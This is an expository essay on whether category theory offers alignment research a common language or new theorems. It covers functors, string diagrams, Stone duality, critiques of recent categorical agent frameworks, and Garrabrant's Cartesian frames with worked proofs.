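# Category theory in alignment theory: a common language or a source of new theorems

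## Alignment formalisms and the basics of category theory

Category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in 1945, and it has since become a standard tool in algebra, topology, logic and parts of computer science. AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Alignment theorists describe agents (systems that choose actions with some regard to the results) in several kinds of mathematics that do not match. A small number of researchers apply category theory to alignment, and many of them hope it can give these theorists a common language. Critics doubt that the language adds anything.

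The theoretical end of alignment research is called agent foundations. The essay *Agent foundations* describes it as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon, agents, almost exclusively through mathematics. Good definitions therefore matter a great deal, but they are scarce. A document from the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory, lists agency, intelligence, flourishing and control among the core ideas of AI safety that still lack a good mathematical abstraction.

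### The formalisms

Suppose a driver can take the motorway or the back road, and traffic can be light or heavy. Several mathematical structures can describe this situation. A Cartesian frame is a table with the driver's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. Mathematicians already knew such tables as Chu spaces. A finite factored set represents the four possible worlds as a product of two factors, road and traffic. The factors determine which facts are independent and which come earlier in time. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, so arrows run from road and traffic to arrival time. A generalised model consists of features (road, traffic, arrival time), the environments those features can describe, and a probability distribution over the environments.

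Game theory treats the other drivers as players with their own strategies and payoffs. An open game leaves its inputs and outputs open, so a theorist can build the game for a whole road network from one small game per driver. To model a driver who has not finished computing the shortest route, a theorist can use probability over logical sentences, which assigns degrees of belief to mathematical statements that the reasoner has neither proved nor refuted.

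Some other lines of work start from a theorem or a notation and look for agents to apply it to. Theorists have drawn decision problems as string diagrams, including Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills boxes with money based on a forecast of the player's choice. Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, a categorical result about self-reference, is relevant to agents that model each other. Regulator theorems, from control theory, give conditions under which a controller must contain a model of what it controls. Work on compositional safety guarantees aims to derive a guarantee for a whole system from guarantees for its parts, and much of it belongs to Safeguarded AI, a British project with £59 million in funding. In the discussion thread *Category Theory* (2026), the mathematician John Baez wrote that most people working on AI safety and category theory are involved in that project, though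 he added that its subject is "not exactly" alignment. He described its goal as letting people give an AI system an exact task and check that it does exactly that.

The mismatch makes it hard to transfer results from one formalism to another. Suppose someone proves, for tables of choices, that a certain kind of agent can always secure a certain outcome. To apply the result to a game described by players, strategies and payoffs, a game theorist must decide which parts of the game count as the agent's options, which count as the environment's, and what a "world" is. She must then check that the proof still holds after the conversion. A colleague who wants the same result for causal graphs has to start over.

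Theorists also can't simply agree on a single formalism. In the essay *a phylogeny of agents*, an economist, a biologist and a cognitive scientist watch the same ant colony. The economist sees a market, the biologist sees living organisms, and the cognitive scientist sees a system that processes information. Each has good evidence, since the economic models predict how the ants forage and the biological ones explain how the colony adapts. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* treats a theorem as a tool for drawing conclusion B insofar as abstraction A fits the situation. An AI system may fit different abstractions in different contexts, so theorists have a reason to keep several.

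### Objects, arrows and functors

A category consists of objects, arrows (also called morphisms) between them, and a rule for composing arrows. Each arrow $f: X \to Y$ has a source $X$ and a target $Y$. Whenever the target of $f$ is the source of $g$, the two arrows have a composite $g \circ f$, read "g after f". *Notes on Category Theory* (Perrone, 2019) gives the two usual axioms. Every object $X$ has an identity arrow $\mathrm{id}_X$, and composing an arrow with it leaves that arrow unchanged. Composition is also associative, $h \circ (g \circ f) = (h \circ g) \circ f$, so a chain of arrows can be written without brackets.

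One of Perrone's examples is a category whose objects are goods, with an arrow from $x$ to $y$ whenever $x$ costs no more than $y$. Each good has an identity arrow because it costs no more than itself. Arrows compose because if $x$ costs no more than $y$, and $y$ no more than $z$, then $x$ costs no more than $z$. If a cup and a book both cost ten euros, there are arrows between them in both directions, and each arrow is the inverse of the other. An arrow with an inverse is called an isomorphism, and the objects it connects are isomorphic. The cup and the book are therefore isomorphic, which means this category doesn't distinguish them even though they are different goods.

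There is at most one arrow between two goods, but there are usually many between two sets in the category of sets, where the arrows are functions. *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* (Selinger, 2009) lists another category that also has sets as its objects but has relations as its arrows, so the objects alone do not determine the category. Anyone who wants a category of agents therefore has to decide what counts as an arrow from one agent to another, and a different decision can make different theorems true.

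Eilenberg and Mac Lane did not define categories for their own sake. They were after natural transformations, which are consistent ways of passing from one functor to another, and functors are maps between categories. *Who needs category theory?* (2018) quotes Peter Freyd's remark that "categories are what one must define in order to define functors", and that functors in turn are needed for natural transformations. A functor $F$ from a category $\mathbf{C}$ to a category $\mathbf{D}$ sends each object $X$ to an object $FX$ and each arrow $f: X \to Y$ to an arrow $Ff: FX \to FY$, subject to

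$$F(\mathrm{id}_X) = \mathrm{id}_{FX}, \qquad F(g \circ f) = Fg \circ Ff.$$

One functor from probability sends each set $X$ to the set of probability distributions on $X$ with finitely many non-zero entries. It sends a function $f: X \to Y$ to the map that gives each $y$ the total probability of the elements $f$ takes to it. If $X$ is the six faces of a fair die and $f$ takes each face to "odd" or "even", a distribution with probability 1/6 on each face becomes one with probability 1/2 on each of "odd" and "even". The equation for composites means that grouping outcomes in two steps gives the same distribution as grouping them in one.

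A functor must act on arrows as well as objects, and some constructions fail this requirement. Perrone points out that sending each set $X$ to its group of permutations does not define a functor from sets to groups, because a function from $X$ to $Y$ gives no non-trivial way to turn permutations of $X$ into permutations of $Y$. Some other constructions do act on arrows but reverse their direction. Mathematicians treat these as functors out of the opposite category $\mathbf{C}^{\mathrm{op}}$, which has the objects of $\mathbf{C}$ with every arrow reversed.

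A universal property defines an object by the arrows between it and all other objects, without reference to its contents. For example, the product of $X$ and $Y$ is an object $P$ with arrows $P \to X$ and $P \to Y$ such that any object $Z$ with arrows to $X$ and $Y$ has exactly one arrow to $P$ compatible with them. For sets, $P$ is the set of pairs $(x, y)$. For numbers, with an arrow from $a$ to $b$ whenever $a \le b$, the same definition gives the minimum, so the product of 3 and 5 is 3. Any two objects with the same universal property are isomorphic, so mathematicians speak of "the" product. Freeness is also a universal property. An algebraic structure is free on a set of generators if every choice of images for the generators in another structure of the same kind extends to exactly one structure-preserving map.

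### Monoidal categories and string diagrams

Composition joins processes end to end. A monoidal category also has an operation $\otimes$ that puts them side by side, combining $f: A \to C$ and $g: B \to D$ into $f \otimes g: A \otimes B \to C \otimes D$, and a unit object $I$ that represents "nothing here". Sets form one monoidal category when $A \otimes B$ is the set of pairs and $I$ is a one-element set, and another when $A \otimes B$ is the disjoint union, so the theorist again has to choose.

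The axioms for $\otimes$ imply, among other things, that

$$(f \otimes \mathrm{id}_D) \circ (\mathrm{id}_A \otimes g) = (\mathrm{id}_C \otimes g) \circ (f \otimes \mathrm{id}_B).$$

If $f$ toasts a slice of bread and $g$ boils an egg, this equation means that doing the two jobs in either order gives the same result. The equation is easier to read as a string diagram, where each object is a wire and each arrow is a box with wires going in and out. Both sides then show two separate wires with one box on each, and sliding one box along its wire past the other turns the left side into the right.

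Sliding a box is a valid proof step because of a theorem that Selinger attributes to André Joyal and Ross Street. An equation follows from the axioms of monoidal categories if and only if one can deform the diagram of its left side into the diagram of its right side within the plane, without letting boxes or wires cross or come loose from the border. *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016) concludes that string diagrams can supply "bona-fide proofs" as well as illustrations.

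The "only if" half rules out some equations. For example, a box $h$ with no wires can be drawn inside a closed loop of wire or outside it. No deformation in the plane turns one picture into the other without $h$ crossing a wire, and the corresponding equation does not follow from the axioms. In a symmetric monoidal category, which adds a well-behaved swap $A \otimes B \to B \otimes A$, wires may cross, only the connections matter, and the two pictures are equal. Whether a proof by redrawing is valid therefore depends on the kind of category. Joyal and Street's proof for the planar case covers only deformations in which all wires keep running from left to right throughout, and Selinger states the version for arbitrary planar deformations as a conjecture.

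### Equivalence, and a count of homomorphisms

Two functors $F: \mathbf{C} \to \mathbf{D}$ and $G: \mathbf{D} \to \mathbf{C}$ are strict inverses if composing them in either order returns every object and arrow to itself. Mathematicians rarely need that much. An equivalence of categories requires only that $GFX$ be isomorphic to $X$, and $FGY$ to $Y$, by isomorphisms that are compatible with all the arrows. Perrone proves a convenient test for this. A functor $F$ is part of an equivalence exactly when it matches the arrows $X \to X'$ one-to-one with the arrows $FX \to FX'$, for every pair of objects $X$ and $X'$ in $\mathbf{C}$, and every object of $\mathbf{D}$ is isomorphic to some $FX$.

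Perrone's main example comes from linear algebra. One category has the natural numbers as objects and, as arrows from $m$ to $n$, the matrices that turn $m$ coordinates into $n$. The other has the finite-dimensional real vector spaces as objects and the linear maps between them as arrows. The functor that sends $n$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$ and each matrix to its linear map passes the test. The categories are not identical, since the matrix category has only one object of dimension two and there are infinitely many two-dimensional vector spaces. Still, any question about linear maps has the same answer for matrices, provided it does not depend on which isomorphic copy of a space one uses.

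The gain is larger when the two sides look less alike. A Boolean algebra is a set with operations "and", "or" and "not" and elements 0 and 1 that obey the laws of propositional logic. The subsets of any set $X$ form a Boolean algebra, written $P(X)$, with intersection, union and complement as the operations. An atom is a smallest non-zero element, so the atoms of $P(X)$ are the subsets with one member. According to *A Short Introduction to Stone Duality (Topology)*, every finite Boolean algebra is isomorphic to the algebra of subsets of its atoms, so an algebra with two atoms has four elements and one with three atoms has eight. A homomorphism is a map between Boolean algebras that preserves the operations.

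To count the homomorphisms from the 4-element algebra to the 8-element one using the definition, we start with all $8^4 = 4{,}096$ functions. Homomorphisms send 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, which leaves 64. The two atoms of the 4-element algebra are each other's complements, so the image of one determines the image of the other, which leaves 8. We then only need to check that each of the 8 respects "or", because by *Definitions and statement* a map that respects "or", 0 and "not" also respects the rest.

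The functor sends a finite set $X$ to $P(X)$ and a function $f: X \to Y$ to the preimage map $f^{-1}: P(Y) \to P(X)$, which takes a subset of $Y$ to the set of all elements that $f$ sends into it. The functor therefore reverses the direction of arrows. *Stone Duality for Boolean Algebras* uses the same preimage construction for a much wider class of algebras. nLab's *FinSet*, an entry in a wiki on category theory, states the general result that this functor gives an equivalence between finite Boolean algebras and the opposite of the category of finite sets. Homomorphisms from $P(\{a,b\})$ to $P(\{1,2,3\})$ therefore correspond one-to-one to functions from $\{1,2,3\}$ to $\{a,b\}$. Such a function sends each of three elements to one of two values, so there are $2^3 = 8$ homomorphisms. For example, the function that sends 1 and 2 to $a$ and 3 to $b$ corresponds to the homomorphism that sends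 $\{a\}$ to $\{1,2\}$ and $\{b\}$ to $\{3\}$.

The direct method has a shortcut in this case. According to nLab's *BoolAlg*, the free Boolean algebra on $n$ generators is the algebra of subsets of a set with $2^n$ elements. For $n = 1$ that is the 4-element algebra, so a homomorphism out of it amounts to a choice of one element in the target, which has 8. But the shortcut doesn't work for homomorphisms from the 8-element algebra to the 16-element one, because free algebras on finitely many generators have 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on elements, never 8. Working from the definition would mean checking $16^8$ functions, about 4.3 billion. Under the equivalence, the homomorphisms correspond to functions from a 4-element set to a 3-element set, so there are $3^4 = 81$. One can also get this number directly by noticing that a homomorphism must divide the target's four atoms among the source's three,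 but that amounts to rediscovering the duality.

### What survives translation

An equivalence preserves whatever can be expressed with arrows, composition and isomorphism, such as which objects are isomorphic, which object is a product of which, and which diagrams commute (meaning that different routes of arrows give the same composite). If the equivalence reverses arrows, the arrows in these statements are reversed too. Six of the eight functions from $\{1,2,3\}$ to $\{a,b\}$ hit both $a$ and $b$, so it follows without further proof that exactly six of the eight corresponding homomorphisms send different elements to different elements.

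An equivalence need not preserve facts that can't be stated in that vocabulary. For example, matrices and vector spaces differ in the number of objects of dimension two, as noted above. A proof of equivalence also applies only to the categories it covers. The correspondence between finite sets and finite Boolean algebras does not extend to all sets and all Boolean algebras, because an infinite Boolean algebra may have no atoms. It can be extended to all Boolean algebras by replacing sets with a suitable kind of topological space.

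A functor that is not part of an equivalence guarantees much less. It preserves commuting diagrams and isomorphisms, because both are defined by equations between composites. But it can send non-isomorphic objects to the same object, as the functor from topological spaces to their sets of points does. It can also fail to preserve a property of an arrow, such as being one-to-one. Perrone's example is the functor that sends a graph to its set of connected components. The map from two unconnected vertices to the same two vertices joined by an edge is one-to-one on vertices, but the functor turns it into a map that sends two components to one. A researcher who builds a functor from one theory of agents to another therefore knows that it preserves composites and isomorphisms, but needs a separate argument for anything else she wants to carry across.

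Such losses can be used to prove theorems. For example, no continuous map $r$ from a disc to its boundary circle leaves every point of the circle in place. Such a map would satisfy $r \circ i = \mathrm{id}$, where $i$ is the inclusion of the circle in the disc. The fundamental group is a functor that sends a space with a marked point to the group of loops through that point, where loops that deform into one another count as the same. It sends the circle to the integers (how many times a loop winds round) and the disc to the trivial group, since every loop in a disc shrinks to a point. If $r$ existed, the identity on the integers would factor through a group with one element, which is impossible. Perrone notes that this result gives a very short proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, that every continuous map from a disc to itself leaves some point in place.

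## The case for a common language and the charge of redescription

The case for a common language of agents has three premises. First, theorists who use different formalisms study overlapping things. For example, a driver who picks a road in a game can also be described as the agent in a Cartesian frame. Second, structure-preserving maps connect the formalisms, or researchers can build such maps. Third, applying such a map to a theorem about one formalism yields a theorem about another. If all three hold, theorists can prove a result about agents once and reuse it across formalisms.

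The overlap is easy to grant, at least in examples like the driver's. The other two premises need actual maps and actual theorems.

### The promises

The Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), which announced an online summit for May of that year, describes a "hammer and nail situation" in which applied category theorists have tools for building and layering abstractions, and many people in AI safety feel a need for good ones. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* traces the summit to exchanges between the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does foundational mathematical research on AI safety. David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant organised six three-hour sessions with the modest goals of bringing the two communities together, learning how the other side thinks, and finding possible collaborations.

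Hirsh, a category theorist, attended the summit as recorder. He repeatedly heard someone from AI safety frame a problem and someone else, often a category theorist, question its central concept. When one person wanted to control AI to reduce existential risk, the reply was to ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the questioners, but in most of the conversations he heard, nobody explicitly tried to move from questioning the concepts to supplying tools. He suggested another summit, *Testing the Right Abstractions*, where people from both fields could find out whether any of the abstractions were good for the job.

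Hirsh found a better model in how mathematicians dealt with Russell's paradox. They gave up the assumption that every description defines a set and set explicit rules for building sets. Hirsh thought Garrabrant's lecture on finite factored sets did something similar for causality. Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs takes the variables as given, whereas Garrabrant makes the division of the world into variables part of the mathematics. That is a real change of abstraction, but Garrabrant proved the central result, the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, without category theory, so it doesn't support the case for categorical tools.

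Others have promised more from category theory. In an April 2024 talk, *Category Theory*, Kris Brown discussed it as a way to make AI systems interpretable, adaptable and safer. Later that year, in *Evil*, Magnus (2024) asked on a chat server for category theorists what harm applications of their field could do. Noah Chrein answered that category theory might be a route to alignment, arguing that alignment needs interpretability research, which needs a general theory of knowledge representation, which in turn needs category theory. In the same discussion, Owen Lynch made the smaller claim that category theory helps people understand what others are saying in a variety of fields. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists a team within Safeguarded AI that offered to embed other formalisms in its own, or its own in others. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, however, the programme has since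 separated most teams from the plan to integrate everything.

### A category of agent architectures

In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) make the fullest recent attempt to supply the maps between formalisms. They complain that results about reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) or Bayesian inference stay within their own formulations, and that no existing theory explains how to translate an agent from one formalism into another. They propose a category called ArchAgents, whose objects are architectures, or blueprints for agents, and whose arrows are translations between them. Their examples are ordinary reinforcement learning; causal reinforcement learning, which adds knowledge of causes and interventions; schema-based learning, a biologically inspired design that Corbacho and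 Arbib have worked on since the 1990s; and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers all computable environments.

An architecture has three layers. The syntax layer fixes which modules the agent has and how they connect. The knowledge layer fixes what kinds of knowledge the agent can hold and what it can do with them. The constraint layer adds conditions, for instance that the agent's estimates of future reward satisfy the Bellman equation. De los Riscos and colleagues explain the difference between syntax and knowledge with two doctors who have the same syntax layer, since both observe, decide, treat and evaluate, but different knowledge layers. When a treatment starts to fail, one doctor can conclude that two diseases share symptoms and split the old model in two. The other can only lower the estimate of how often the treatment works, say from 80% to 60%.

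An agent is then a pair of functors, here written $S$ and $K$. $S$ sends each module in the syntax layer to an actual function or random process, and $K$ does the same for the operations in the knowledge layer. With this definition translation is easy. Suppose $F$ translates architecture $A$ into architecture $B$, and we have an agent $(S, K)$ for $B$. Composition gives

$$F^*(S, K) = (S \circ F_{\text{syntax}},\; K \circ F_{\text{knowledge}}),$$

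which is an interpretation of $A$. To run a module of $A$, one looks up its counterpart in $B$ and does what the agent for $B$ does there. The only fact this uses is that two functors compose to a functor. However, the result may violate the constraints of $A$, because an arrow in ArchAgents need not respect them.

To deal with this, de los Riscos and colleagues single out the translations that never produce a violation, which they call admissibility-preserving. They state a theorem that agents pull back consistently along these translations (technically, the projection from agents to architectures is a fibration). The proof is a two-sentence sketch. One sentence cites a standard construction, and the other repeats the definition of admissibility-preserving. Anyone who wants to move an agent between two particular architectures still has to show, without help from the theorem, that the translation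 respects the constraints.

The definition of an agent also has a flaw, as a short calculation shows. The knowledge layer is a hypergraph category, a monoidal category in which wires can bend. For each object $X$ it contains an arrow $I \to X \otimes X$, which starts two wires from nothing, and an arrow $X \otimes X \to I$, which ends two wires. Joining these arrows produces an S-shaped wire, which the axioms make equal to a straight one. The functor $K$ must preserve this equation.

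In the category of sets, with pairs as $\otimes$ and a one-element set as $I$, the arrow that starts two wires is a fixed pair $(a, b)$, and the arrow that ends two wires is the function that discards both its inputs. The S-shaped wire takes an element $x$, adds the pair to get $(x, a, b)$, and discards $x$ and $a$, which leaves $b$. A straight wire leaves $x$, so $x = b$ for every $x$, and the set has only one element. An agent in this category has only one possible state of knowledge, so it can't learn anything. The same argument works for random processes, because there too the only arrow into $I$ is the one that discards everything.

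De los Riscos and colleagues list sets and random processes among the typical settings. Their worked example is an agent that learns a table of estimated rewards, and the agent's knowledge layer needs infinitely many states. They could avoid the problem by giving up bent wires and keeping only the copying and discarding operations.

Another gap, which they acknowledge, is that their compatibility condition between syntax and knowledge generally fails if a neural network replaces the table. The knowledge layer prescribes a change to one entry, but a training step adjusts the network's parameters, which can change many estimates at once. Finding a weaker condition that neural networks could satisfy remains an open problem.

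An appendix states eighteen further results without proofs, and proving them is one of the first items in the work plan. According to these statements, ordinary reinforcement learning is a degenerate case of causal reinforcement learning, the causal version can express strictly more, AIXI does not split into independent modules, and some universal architecture contains every other. These results might well interest people outside category theory. But the statement about the degenerate case assumes a translation that discards causal structure and turns causal constraints into Bellman-type ones, which is most of what one would want to see proved. Three of the eighteen give essentially the same fact, that two components are isomorphic exactly when the arrows into them from everywhere else correspond. This follows from the Yoneda lemma, a basic theorem of category theory, and holds in every category,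 so it is not specific to agents.

De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no theory yet describing property preservation or transfer across architectures." They have proposed maps but have not yet used one to transfer a theorem.

Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, applies the vocabulary of category theory to systems built on large language models. Wang separates the phase in which a user and a model draw up a workflow from the one in which agents execute it. The paper defines categories for transformers (the neural networks behind language models), for agents and for workflows. A transformer becomes a partially ordered set of labelled operations, such as word embedding or layer normalization, where the order determines which operations must come before others. According to one theorem, people can build a workflow using only steps placed one after another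 or side by side exactly when no four of its steps form a certain N-shaped pattern. Wang took this result from earlier work, and its statement involves no categories.

The definition of a transformer does not include the network's numerical weights as a separate component. Unless the labels include them, two networks with the same wiring are isomorphic even if one gives honest answers and the other gives deceptive ones.

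### The charge of redescription

Category theorists are familiar with the charge of redescription. In *Category theory is just a language*, Nicodemus (2023) asked colleagues how to argue about whether a new perspective has any content. He assumed they had all at some time picked up an enthusiastic paper that reformulated everything and thought, "Ok, but ... what is the point?"

The charge also rests on three claims. Anyone can unfold a categorical statement into an ordinary one, so category theory makes nothing provable that was not already provable. Researchers make the hard conceptual choices before they build their functors. And a functor carries over only what its two categories encode.

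The claim about unfolding is correct, because definitions reduce "functor" and "product" to sets and functions, and a patient mathematician could remove these words from any proof about Cartesian frames. In the thread that Nicodemus started, Evan Washington compared this with plane geometry, which can be written with lines alone or with points and lines and has essentially the same theorems either way. But the word "prime" could be removed from number theory in the same way, and nobody concludes that number theorists should do without it. John Baez answered that by the same reasoning nobody needed boats or a tunnel to cross the English Channel, since people can swim it. Washington himself pointed to programming languages. Many of them can express exactly the same computable functions, yet programmers don't write everything in machine code.

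So the unfolding claim shows only that category theory is dispensable in principle, and the real dispute is about practice. In the same thread, Matteo Capucci, himself an applied category theorist, put the sceptic's case that a better language is not very useful for repeating what people have already said. Its users must say things that are new and that interest speakers of the old language. Capucci found little applied category theory, including his own, that clearly does both. He added that outsiders may prefer one sentence in their own hard language to pages in the categorical one. Baez recalled a similar remark by the mathematician Tim Gowers. People say that category theory makes trivial results trivially trivial, but Gowers was content for them to be trivial. In the discussion that Magnus opened, Cole Comfort more bluntly called category theorists' belief in their usefulness outside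 academia "a delusion of grandeur".

The claim about conceptual choices fits much of the work so far. A functor from games to Cartesian frames only records earlier decisions about options and worlds. Similarly, someone has to judge which parts of a learning algorithm are "knowledge" and which are "syntax". De los Riscos and colleagues remark that this distinction may disappear in simple cases like their reward table. Still, working with the arrows can sometimes lead a theorist to correct these choices. If a construction does nothing sensible with the arrows, as happened with permutation groups, the theorist has to change the definition.

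The last claim is the most damaging to the hope of moving theorems. Suppose a functor from games to tables keeps every player's options and the outcomes but drops the payoffs. A theorem about which outcomes a driver can force still holds after the move, because it depends only on options and outcomes. A theorem about equilibrium, where no driver gains by switching roads alone, has no counterpart, because the tables don't record payoffs. A theorist can add payoffs to the tables, but then she has to decide how arrows between tables should treat them, which is again a conceptual choice.

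### What the language might gain

Defenders reply that a common language can be useful even if every result it yields could in principle be proved without it, because it can shorten proofs. For example, the duality between finite sets and finite Boolean algebras replaced a search through billions of functions with a one-line count. Proofs about agents won't automatically get shorter in the same way, since this gain came from an equivalence that somebody had already proved.

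Another possible gain is discovery. Baez gave the example of the theorem that all functors preserve split coequalizers, which glue parts of an object together in a way that equations between arrows describe completely. He argued that without category theory one can state particular instances but cannot even think the general fact. Capucci agreed, but said he had been talking about *applied* category theory, for which this example was perhaps not the best. Rémy Tuyéras, in the thread that Magnus started, described how discovery might work in an application. One takes the part of a field that category theory can already express and extends it with categorical constructions. The attempt is promising if the extension comes closer to one of the field's goals than the field's existing language could. Tuyéras said the usual obstacle is that people in the field see no reason to learn the extension,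 so the category theorist has to build it into software and show that the software outperforms the alternatives.

Categorical definitions also make errors easier to find. The calculation with the S-shaped wire took a few lines because de los Riscos and colleagues had written their definition of an agent in standard terms with known consequences. The same mistake could have gone unnoticed for years in an essay on knowledge and architecture without formal definitions. Baez hopes for a similar benefit in software, and suggests in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that programs based on general abstract mathematics are more flexible and easier to verify formally.

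The defence that best suits alignment is that category theory can help find the right definitions. When Moby-Dick (2026) asked in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* who works on the subject, Jonty Male pointed to agent foundations, where the search for definitions increasingly uses tools from applied category theory. A field at this stage may have good reasons for having few theorems. In the "just a language" thread, Morgan Rogers estimated that the groundwork for a categorical approach to another area takes more work than a PhD thesis, and that the project can stop if there is no convincing proof of concept by then. Damiano Mazza observed that set theory is also literally a language, and that he had never heard anyone say so dismissively. Washington wondered whether people had dismissed it that way in the 1890s.

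Rogers also gave the best reply to this defence. Someone could reasonably dismiss Esperanto as "just a language" because it has so little literature, and a Bible scholar would learn little from an Esperanto Bible beyond how its modern translator read the text. By that standard, the value of a categorical language for agents depends on what new work people write in it.

### Four grades of contribution

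Arguments this general can't settle the matter, because an attempt may succeed at one of these things and fail at another. A four-grade scale makes it possible to judge each attempt separately.

| Grade | What the work delivers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | Known definitions and results in categorical terms | The Yoneda lemma as a statement about components of an agent |
| 2. Translated definition | A counterpart in one formalism for a concept from another | The product of two sets corresponds to the minimum of two numbers |
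| 3. Transferred theorem | A result in one formalism that follows from a result in another by applying the map | The number of homomorphisms between Boolean algebras, from a count of functions between sets |
| 4. New theorem | A result that one can state without categorical vocabulary, and that someone first proved with categorical tools | The last of the Weil conjectures |

The Weil conjectures concern how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. Pierre Deligne proved the last of them in 1974 using machinery that Alexander Grothendieck and his school had built with category theory. By contrast, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does not qualify for grade 4. It has a short proof using functors, but Brouwer proved it more than thirty years before category theory existed.

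Grade 4 needs two further checks, because a theorem can meet the definition and still support the critics. One is whether anybody outside category theory wanted the result, which is Capucci's requirement that the speakers of the old language should care. A mathematician can work out a special case of any categorical theorem and get a plain statement that nobody has proved before, but it may be of no interest, like the number of homomorphisms between two small Boolean algebras.

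The other check is whether an elementary proof would have been as easy. If so, the categorical tools were not needed. The count of homomorphisms fails because a direct argument about atoms gives the same number without any functor. People often find a simple argument once they know a theorem is true, so we should judge how hard the elementary proof would have been to find beforehand. Deligne's theorem passes both checks, because number theorists had wanted it for decades and no elementary proof of the general case is known.

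The grades measure how much category theory contributed to a result, not how important the result is. So Garrabrant's fundamental theorem gets no grade, even if it turns out to be the most useful theorem in agent foundations.

Defenders can still object that the scale undervalues concepts. In the thread that Nicodemus started, Baez said that much of applied category theory is about building tools, and that short, snappy theorems are not its main point. His example was software for modelling epidemics, which uses a universal construction called a pullback to stratify a model, or divide its population into groups. He argued that without category theory one could program this for one particular sort of model, whereas the categorical version covers a very wide range of them. The scale has no grade for such a tool, and it would also give a low grade to Eilenberg and Mac Lane's founding paper,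 which is famous for its definitions.

The objection is right that a grade 2 definition that changes how people think about agents could easily matter more than a grade 4 theorem. But a claim that a concept has changed a field also needs evidence. In the discussion that Magnus opened, Baez offered a demanding test, which is that mathematics becomes applied when it affects people who don't care about the mathematics. A definition of agency would pass this test if alignment researchers with no interest in categories used it because it helped them with a problem they already had.

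## Cartesian frames: agents described as Chu spaces

Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in October 2020 in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. In the first post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he objects to models of agency that take the agent and its environment as given, with fixed inputs and outputs. He starts with only a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the environment's options, and whose entries are the resulting worlds. From the pattern of entries, he tries to recover inputs, outputs and even time.

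A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ and $E$ are sets and the dot is a function from $A \times E$ to $W$. If the agent picks $a$ and the environment picks $e$, the resulting world is $a \cdot e$. Garrabrant wanted a calculus of what an agent *could* do, so a frame contains no payoffs and doesn't specify what the agent will or should do.

### The umbrella matrix

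In the lecture slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant works through the case of an agent who either carries an umbrella ($u$) or doesn't ($n$), while the weather is either rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). If the agent chooses without seeing the weather, the frame is

$$C_1 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

where $ur$ is the world with an umbrella and rain, and so on.

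Garrabrant represents a property of the world as the set $S$ of worlds that have it. The agent can ensure $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$, and can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it. The agent controls $S$ if it can do both, and the sets it can control take over the role of outputs. In $C_1$ there are exactly two such sets, $\{ur, us\}$ ("I have an umbrella") and $\{nr, ns\}$ ("I have none").

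Observable sets take over the role of inputs. An agent observes $S$ if it can make any of its choices depend on $S$. More exactly, for every two rows $a_0$ and $a_1$ there must be a row $a$ that carries out the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$; otherwise do $a_1$", which means that for every column $e$

$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e.$$

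In $C_1$ the agent does not observe rain, the set $\{ur, nr\}$, because the policy "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would need a row containing $ur$ and $ns$, and $C_1$ has no such row. The agent observes only the empty set and $W$, which carry no information.

If the agent sees the weather before choosing, it has two further policies. It can carry the umbrella exactly when it rains ($u \leftrightarrow r$) or exactly when the sun shines ($u \leftrightarrow s$):

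$$C_2 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us \end{array}$$

Now every mixture of two rows is also a row, so the agent observes rain. It also controls two more sets, one of which is $\{ur, ns\}$, "my umbrella matches the weather". The matrix does not mark carrying an umbrella as a basic action and matching the weather as a derived one, and Garrabrant did not want to favour either reading.

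The definitions have some odd consequences. Suppose we add a third column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, so that every row has the same world $m$ in that column. Then the agent controls nothing, because it can't prevent a set that contains $m$ or ensure a set that doesn't. Yet it observes the meteor, because all its policies agree in that column, so it carries out every conditional policy there without doing anything. For the same reason, an agent with only one row observes everything.

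### Observable and controllable sets never overlap

Garrabrant's first substantial theorem is that if the environment is non-empty, no set is both observable and controllable. The proof starts from the lemma that if $S$ is observable, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside $S$.

Suppose some column $e$ were mixed, with $a_0 \cdot e$ outside $S$ and $a_1 \cdot e$ inside. Since $S$ is observable, some row $a$ carries out the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$; otherwise do $a_1$". If $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, it must equal $a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside $S$. If $a \cdot e$ is outside $S$, it must equal $a_1 \cdot e$, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

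The theorem now follows. If the agent controls $S$, one row lies entirely inside $S$ and another lies entirely outside it. Every column then contains a world from each of these rows, so it is mixed, and $S$ is not observable. This argument requires the environment to have at least one column. If there are no columns, any agent that has an option controls and observes every set.

The theorem is compatible with the fact that people switch on lamps and then see that they are on. The decisions a person makes after seeing the lamp belong to a different frame, in which the lamp's state is part of the environment. In that frame she observes the lamp but no longer controls it.

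The theorem may be useful, but its proof uses only rows and columns, with no functors, universal properties or arrows between frames. It is therefore not evidence for the value of categorical tools.

### Arrows between frames

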